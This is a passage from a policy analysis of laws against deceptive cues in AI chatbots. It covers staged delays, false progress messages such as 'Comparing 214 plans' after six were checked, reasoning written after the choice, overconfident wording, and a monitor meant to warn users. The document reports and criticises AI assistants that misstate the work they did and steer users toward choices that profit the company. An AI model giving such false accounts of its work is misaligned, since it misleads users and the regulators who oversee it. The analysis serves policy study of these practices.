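Only the dismissible warning had a reliable effect compared with no intervention. Half of the people who got no intervention chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The warning that required a reply had no clear benefit, but the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

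The successful warning didn't make people report more manipulation. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. People may resist a recommendation without being able to say what was wrong with it, so a law that selected notices by whether users remember them could favor the wrong ones.

The groups were small, and no participant actually had to stay in the hotel. The detector also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible warnings, it reacted to about 4 of the 18 exchanges in which no manipulation was scheduled. The main score counted only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't measure whether the barking also put people off good advice. The session lasted 30 to 40 minutes, too short to tell whether participants would ignore the dog after a month.

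The study still supports giving a specific warning at the moment of choice rather than a general one at the start. But a monitor that reads only the conversation couldn't detect that a reported search never happened. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that a monitor can itself steer users, and they want independent audits of such tools.

### Disclosing a delay whose purpose is to mislead

If a company delays a finished answer to make it seem carefully considered, the tactic works only while users believe the system is still processing. Disclosing the delay would end that belief. The company would then have a slower product with no benefit in return, so it would remove the delay, and a disclosure rule would have the same effect as a ban.

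Scientific American describes a similar problem with bots that hide what they are. Researchers who ran one experiment thought people should consent to such deception, but not each time they meet a bot, because the deception would then fail. Blanket permission in advance avoids that problem but raises other ethical questions.

But some delays have other uses. Tan and colleagues suggest that a learning tool could use the pause to ask students what they expect the answer to include. The pause would still serve that purpose if it were disclosed, and students would understand from the question why they are waiting. There is little evidence that a pause alone encourages reflection. In Tan and colleagues' study, only five of the 140 people who described a delay's effect mentioned using the time productively.

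Gradual display of a stored answer may also remain useful after disclosure, if it helps by making the text easier to read. Chen and colleagues proposed an experiment to test this, but until someone runs it, regulators have little basis for treating all gradually displayed text as deceptive.

The claim that the duty works as a ban also depends on people noticing the disclosure. A company could put it in pale gray type, keep the delay and then cite the disclosure as proof of honesty. The law would have to require the disclosure during the wait, preferably with a button reading "Show answer now". A student who wanted time to think could ignore the button. A delay that only made the answer look considered would stop working once users learned that the answer was ready.

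### Would a "deception mode" help?

Mike Elgan, in *AI chatbots need ‘deception mode’* (2026), proposes a law that would switch off a chatbot's humanlike features by default. Companies would have to remove imitation empathy, humor, a personalized tone and claims to have feelings. They could offer these behind a button labeled "deception mode", which users would have to press each time they used the chatbot. Elgan credits the idea to Jesse Gray, a bioethicist at Ghent University, who proposed it for therapy chatbots.

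The less humanlike default is the strongest part of the proposal, because it protects people who never open the settings. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that every chatbot could have this default without necessarily becoming less helpful.

Consent could remove the deception from a companion chatbot's "I missed you" if the user understands that the line is pretense and wants it anyway, as a theatergoer does. This condition is hard to meet. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, argues that users of a "caring" chatbot would need clear information that it will never truly care, even if they come to feel that it does. A consent button wouldn't stop that feeling, and someone who pressed it every day would probably stop noticing the label. The button also covers both harmless jokes and false claims about emotions, so a user who wanted the jokes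 would have to accept the false claims too.

Consent wouldn't solve the problem of a false "Comparing 214 plans" message. The user wants the number to judge the recommendation, and agreeing to an unspecified falsehood doesn't tell her that the real number is 6. The mode's default setting wouldn't remove the message either, because a plan count isn't an especially human feature. Elgan's column begins with artificial delays, but his list of features to switch off doesn't mention delays, progress messages or confident wording.

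In *How to dehumanize AI chatbots* (2026), Elgan offers instructions that users can paste into a chatbot to have it call itself "the system", avoid flattery and label its confidence as high, moderate, low or unknown. Using them is free and needs no legislation, but the labels would be the model's own estimates, and a user who asked for them might trust them too much.

### Which duty suits which cue, and what it would cost

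| Cue | Most suitable duty | Likely cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staged delay | Notice during the wait, with a way to skip it | Almost nothing, since deleting the delay also complies |
| False progress message | Report to the regulator, backed by logs | Low to moderate, depending on how long it must keep logs |
| Displayed reasoning | Notice saying whether the text is a summary or came after the choice | Low, if the model's supplier documents this |
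| Confident wording | Measured accuracy | High, because testing takes expert time and goes out of date |

A disclosure notice wouldn't fix a false progress message. It would be absurd to show users "Comparing 214 plans" and then add a notice that reads "We checked 6." The company should correct the message instead. Requiring the company to report, with logs as evidence, could help the regulator check whether it had made the correction.

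Testing accuracy would be the heaviest burden. If an insurance expert needs ten minutes to check each recommendation, checking 120 takes 20 hours. Repeating the test for five major model updates a year would take 100 hours, for one kind of question. A large company could easily manage this, but a two-person company might not. The law could let small developers skip testing if they remove phrases such as "I am certain", or let them use a supplier's test results if the test covered similar questions.

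Public reports take little effort to write, but developers can easily leave them empty. Developers who share models on Hugging Face can publish a fact sheet called a model card, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites a count in which only 17.4% had filled in the section on bias, risks and limitations. A mandatory form would get more replies, though many might be boilerplate. It should ask for checkable facts, such as the length of each added delay and the results of any tests on customers.

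The size of the penalties also matters to small companies. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, which covers notices that a chatbot isn't human, would allow up to $1,000 per consumer on top of actual losses, and civil penalties of up to $5 million, even if nobody was misled. Those sums may be reasonable when a company omits one fixed sentence, but they could bankrupt a developer that made an honest mistake, such as showing an accuracy figure that went out of date when a supplier changed its model.

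## What could be banned, and at what cost?

A ban on showing users work that the assistant never did would cost honest companies little, but it would not cover confident wording or most displayed reasoning. Broader bans would cover more false cues, but they would also cover role-play, honest mistakes and, in the United States, some constitutionally protected speech. Critics of new legislation are largely right that deception is already illegal, but they say less about how anyone would discover a fake search. Requiring companies to keep records may therefore matter as much as the wording of a ban.

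### Four draft rules

Here is one sentence of possible rule text for each design, roughly from narrow to broad.

| Design | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Blacklist entry on invented work | "A business must not state or display that an AI system is doing, or has done, work that did not take place." |
| Duty to hold evidence | "Before its AI system makes a claim about how it produced an answer or how often such answers are right, a business must hold evidence that gives it a reasonable basis for the claim." |
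| Ban limited to gain | "A business must not display a false or misleading sign of an AI system's work, reasoning or reliability that is likely to influence a choice from which the business gains." |
| General ban | "A business must not design, train or operate a conversational AI system in a way that is likely to deceive its users." |

The insurance assistant is a test case for all four, and two harder cases show where they go too far or not far enough. In one, a website replays a stored answer in small pieces, with a fixed pause between them, to make the text easier to follow. In the other, a free assistant that earns no commission tells a user that her rash is definitely harmless. Its developer tested it in good faith and believes the wording is accurate, but such answers are right only 80% of the time.

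| Case | Invented work | Evidence | Gain | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Comparing 214 plans" after checking 6 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Reasoning generated after the choice | Doubtful | Probably banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Silent nine-second wait | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on what users infer | Depends on what users infer |
| "I am certain", right 70% of the time | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
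| Pauses that smooth a stored answer | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed if nothing is for sale | Unclear |
| Sincere but overconfident medical answer | Allowed | Allowed until the developer learns of the problem | Allowed | Probably banned |

Under the invented-work rule, an authority would only have to show that 208 of the 214 comparisons never happened. The company could not defend itself by arguing that customers didn't care about the number, which is its best defense under current law. The rule would still need careful wording. Showing "Searching flights" above results from yesterday's search would break it, although a search did take place. Someone could also argue that words appearing one by one display the work of writing them. Lawmakers could add that silence and the speed of text don't count as displays of work, but the rule would then also allow the company's nine-second wait.

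The evidence duty would extend the FTC's rule for advertisers to what an assistant tells its users. It would be hard to meet because a model might write "definitely" about Roman history, tax and car repair within an hour, and nobody can test every topic. Lawmakers could limit the duty to percentages and to advice about health, money and legal rights. The developer in the rash case would comply at first if its tests were sound, but it would have to change the wording once it learned the true rate.

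The gain-based rule targets cases where a company has a reason to deceive. S. 4199, a Senate bill in the U.S. Congress, warns that chatbots may work advertisements into their answers or subtly steer users because of how developers trained the model. A commission agreement is also easier to prove than an intention. But the rule's scope depends on how "gains" is defined. If keeping a user on the service counts, the rule covers nearly every answer from a commercial assistant. If only sales and commissions count, it doesn't cover the case of the rash, where a mistake could do more harm than a poor insurance plan.

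The general ban leaves the fewest gaps but gives companies the least guidance. Joshi and colleagues point out that training doesn't always make a model behave as intended, so dark patterns may persist even when a company tries to remove them. They also accept that an assistant can't present every perspective on every question. A strict reading of a ban on anything "likely to deceive" would therefore make most assistants illegal. Under a lenient reading, a small developer would have to guess which mistakes an authority will forgive.

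### The case for new rules

The best argument for new rules is that case-by-case law works too slowly and wrongly puts the burden of proof on the authority. The authority has to suspect deception, obtain the records and prove an effect on consumers, while the company knows from the start what its software does. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report from the American consumer group Public Citizen, calls for "bold, easily administrable, bright-line rules" and for requiring developers to prove that their systems are not harmful. It lists pauses and ellipses that suggest thought among the features that lead people to treat a chatbot as human. The report argues that companies can remove such features, just as they pay contractors to reduce toxic output.

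In Europe, BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* asks for a general ban on dark patterns together with a blacklist of specific practices. The combination makes sense because companies can check the list to see what to avoid, while the general ban covers tricks not yet invented. BEUC puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more, but that figure covers all such practices and doesn't show how much of the harm comes from false cues. The digital-rights group EFF, in *Digital Fairness in the EU*, also wants explicit prohibitions, but "without resorting to design mandates". The invented-work rule fits that request because it prohibits a false statement without prescribing how to design a chat window.

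Joshi and colleagues address their recommendations to designers, not legislators. Their point that best supports legislation is that consumer law may miss psychological harm. They suggest making role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, which would work better for cues like "I missed you" than for a false search count.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law backed by dozens of advocacy groups, goes further. It would prohibit any wording that implies an answer is equivalent to one from a doctor, lawyer, accountant or other licensed professional. It would also make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. That would cover the sincere answer about the rash if it harmed the user. But the bill doesn't define "injury", so courts would have to decide whether overpaying for insurance counts.

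The model law covers all chatbots. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* supports that choice, finding no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and ordinary chatbots that people use for companionship.

Rules against humanlike design could lead developers to remove phrases that signal uncertainty. Public Citizen includes "I think…" in its list of risky features, though it acknowledges that the phrase makes an answer sound less confident. Without such phrases, an assistant might state everything as fact.

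### The case that existing law is enough

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the most thorough case against new rules. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, regards dark patterns as old tricks with a new name. Fraud law already prohibits deliberate misrepresentation, whether spoken, written or visual, and consumer statutes remove the need to prove intent. On this view, existing law already covers a deceptive cue such as "Comparing 214 plans".

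It also does not matter that a machine produced the words. Dickinson cites a Georgia case about a phone book that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The phone company could be liable even though nobody had meant to write that. A court could treat a model's "I am certain" in much the same way.

The second half of the argument is that new laws have drawbacks. Legislators know too little about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping those rules and can best afford to comply with them. The rules are hard to repeal once passed. Technology-specific laws also tend to regulate one way of doing something and ignore others.

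That last objection is a good reason to drop the words "an AI system" from the first draft rule. The rule would then prohibit any business from claiming work that did not take place. It would cover Office Depot's scan and a fake progress bar on an ordinary travel site, and it wouldn't go out of date when assistants change.

The argument is weaker for tricks that consumers can't detect. Dickinson expects consumers to deal with milder tricks by taking their business elsewhere, which works for an annoying pop-up but not for a false count that looks exactly like a true one. A footnote in the same article cites an economic theory of markets in which buyers can't judge quality even after they buy. Competition may not eliminate fraud in such markets, which include insurance advice.

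Dickinson also describes how courts help people who can't prove what went wrong inside a machine. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, a court can presume carelessness if an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through negligence. The doctrine helped drivers who sued Toyota over sudden acceleration. But unlike those drivers, someone who reads a false plan count doesn't know that something has gone wrong.

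Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change, provided the changes are "rare, modest, and general". A short record-keeping rule might meet that standard, but a long statute on chatbot wording would not.

### When a false display helps the user

Some false displays help people, and a blacklist would prohibit them too. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have concentrated on malicious deception and ignored the useful kind. The invented progress bar that persuaded more people to finish a setup process is a good example, since those people got what they wanted.

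Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie to Me* says that eliminating all deception in technology is "already well beyond impossible". That may be true, but a ban on invented work would cover only one kind of deception.

A better way to judge these cases is to ask whether a truthful display would have worked. Tan and colleagues take this consideration from Adar and colleagues, along with the effect on users' trust over time. The setup screen could have shown "Still working. This can take several minutes." A program that has already checked a tax return could show "Check complete" instead of showing a fake second check. The ban's main drawback is that truthful messages might reassure people slightly less.

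Lawmakers could instead allow a defense for companies that prove the deception benefits users and has no truthful alternative. But benevolent deception benefits the developer by definition, so nearly every company would try the defense, and the rule would lose the simplicity that justified a blacklist.

Delay raises a similar objection, because a pause can make people think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which well-presented delays helped people distinguish good advice from bad and rely less on AI. Their own study gives this little support, since longer waits made no detectable difference to how mentally demanding people found the tasks. Twelve participants said they changed how they worked, for example by double-checking answers or putting more into each prompt to avoid waiting again.

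None of the draft rules prohibits a pause with an honest purpose, but the message displayed during the pause could break one. Tan and colleagues suggest that a message such as "analyzing your request…" can make waiting feel normal and preserve trust. Displaying it when the answer is already finished would break the invented-work rule, because no analysis is happening. The assistant could instead display "Your answer is ready. What do you expect it to say?", which would give the user the same time to think.

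### Would companies hide honest reasoning?

A company that could be liable for misleading reasoning may decide to show none, as some developers already do by default. Users would then lose something that may help them recognize correct answers. Outside researchers would probably lose more, since they use the reasoning to look for faults in models.

The size of this risk depends on the rule. The invented-work ban would barely affect reasoning. The evidence duty would give companies a reason to relabel a panel as "Why this plan". Under a general ban, no label would be safe, so companies would have the strongest incentive to hide everything.

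A ban is less likely to make companies remove honest progress messages. A cautious company could replace "Checked 6 plans" with a plain spinner, but it has a commercial reason to keep true messages because people tend to value a service more when they can see it working (the labor illusion).

### What US free speech law allows

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows a state to ban misleading commercial speech. To restrict truthful commercial speech about lawful activity, the state must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. The Court added in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) that states can't completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if it can be presented without deceiving people.

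The cue "Comparing 214 plans" is false, so a state could ban it. A "Thinking" panel is more likely to be protected under *R.M.J.*, because a new heading might correct it.

These rules apply only to commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a transaction. Courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a product and has an economic motive. A recommendation that earns a commission probably qualifies, but a free answer about Roman history probably doesn't, even if it begins with "I am certain".

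Outside commerce, speech doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Four justices noted in the lead opinion that the government may still restrict false claims made to obtain money or other benefits. The gain-based rule is therefore the safest of the four constitutionally, and the general ban is the most open to challenge.

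The evidence duty falls in between, because it can penalize a true statement that the company hadn't tested. Courts accept this for advertising, within limits. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), an appeals court let the FTC require a clinical trial before a juice company claimed that its products treated disease, but found that the agency hadn't justified demanding two. A regulator that required calibration tests would similarly have to justify how much testing it demanded.

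Courts apply a separate test to compelled disclosure, set out in *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A requirement to display "Checked 6 plans" should easily pass this test.

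Public Citizen proposes a reminder that AI is incapable of emotion, empathy and understanding. This is riskier, because researchers and philosophers disagree about what "understanding" means and whether a model can have it. Longer notices are also riskier. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California notice for unlicensed pregnancy centers partly because their advertisements might have had to carry it in as many as 13 languages.

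Reports to a regulator can also count as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report the length of each added delay would be much easier to defend, since a company would be stating a fact without taking a position on a controversial subject.

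It is less clear whether an AI system's output is protected speech at all. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show users as expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this holds when a company leaves those choices to an AI. The judge in the Character.AI case also left the question open. Companies can also argue that users have a right to receive information regardless of who or what produced it. The uncertainty matters most for wording that a model generates. Most progress messages are ordinary human speech because programmers write them. Misleading ones in a sale are easy to regulate.

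### Records, audits and softer tools

Enforcing a ban on invented work would require evidence of what the system did, which a log can supply without recording anything private. For each recommendation, the company could store the message displayed, the number of plans checked, and the times when the answer was ready and when the user saw it. If each record takes 200 bytes, a service that makes a million recommendations a day would need about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The law could also let courts presume that work didn't happen if the company has no record of it, so companies would gain little by deleting logs.

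The *People-First Chatbot Bill* would give users a right to download their own chat logs, defined as what they provided, what the chatbot generated and records of either. This could leave out useful records. The insurance customer would get another copy of "Comparing 214 plans", but probably not the database queries that prove it false. The bill would also prohibit government bodies from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant. That protects very personal conversations, but it could keep a state attorney general from getting the random sample needed to test "I am certain". An exception for samples without names or other identifying details would reduce this conflict.

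Auditors could do more than read logs, for example by rerunning requests with different hidden instructions. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms pay for independent audits every year. The American model bill instead has providers assess their own chatbots every month, using measures set by the attorney general. These assessments would not be independent, and assessing confident wording would be expensive, since insurance recommendations alone would take about 240 hours of expert time a year.

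Guidance is quicker. The FTC could publish a page saying that it considers invented progress messages deceptive, with "Comparing 214 plans" as an example. This wouldn't require a new law, but a later administration could delete the page, as happened to the agency's post on chatbots and trust. Dickinson also objects that agencies use guidance to avoid public rulemaking and so become less accountable. People who want to rely on existing law therefore have to choose between unofficial guidance and a long wait for court decisions.

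Technical standards could remove some of the guesswork in judging whether a cue is deceptive. One standard might define what "95% confident" means and how to test it. Another might require software to take any number in a progress message directly from the query log, so that nobody could make it up. Large companies would probably dominate the committees that write such standards, and might choose tests that only they can afford.

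Voluntary commitments are formally the weakest tool, but a public promise has legal consequences in the United States. If a company announces "we never add artificial delays" and then adds one, the FTC can challenge the false claim as ordinary deception.

### How the options compare

| Option | Cues reached | What an authority must prove | Risk of overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing consumer law | All three kinds | A misleading cue that is likely to affect a choice | Low |
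| Ban on invented work | Effort | The work did not take place | Low, if silence and text speed are exempt |
| Duty to hold evidence | Certainty, and explicit claims about effort or deliberation | The business lacked a reasonable basis | Moderate, or high if it covers every topic |
| Ban limited to gain | All three kinds | A misleading cue, a likely influence and a gain | Low to moderate, depending on what counts as gain |
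| General ban | All three kinds | Users were likely to be deceived | High |
| Log retention | Effort, and some deliberation | Required records are missing | Low, unless the logs include conversations |
| Access for auditors | All three kinds | Nothing before the audit | Moderate, because of private chats and trade secrets |
| Guidance | Same as existing law | Same as existing law | Low |
| Technical standards | Effort and certainty | The product departs from the standard | Moderate, if only large companies can comply |
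| Voluntary commitments | Whatever the company promised | A broken promise that matters to consumers | Very low |
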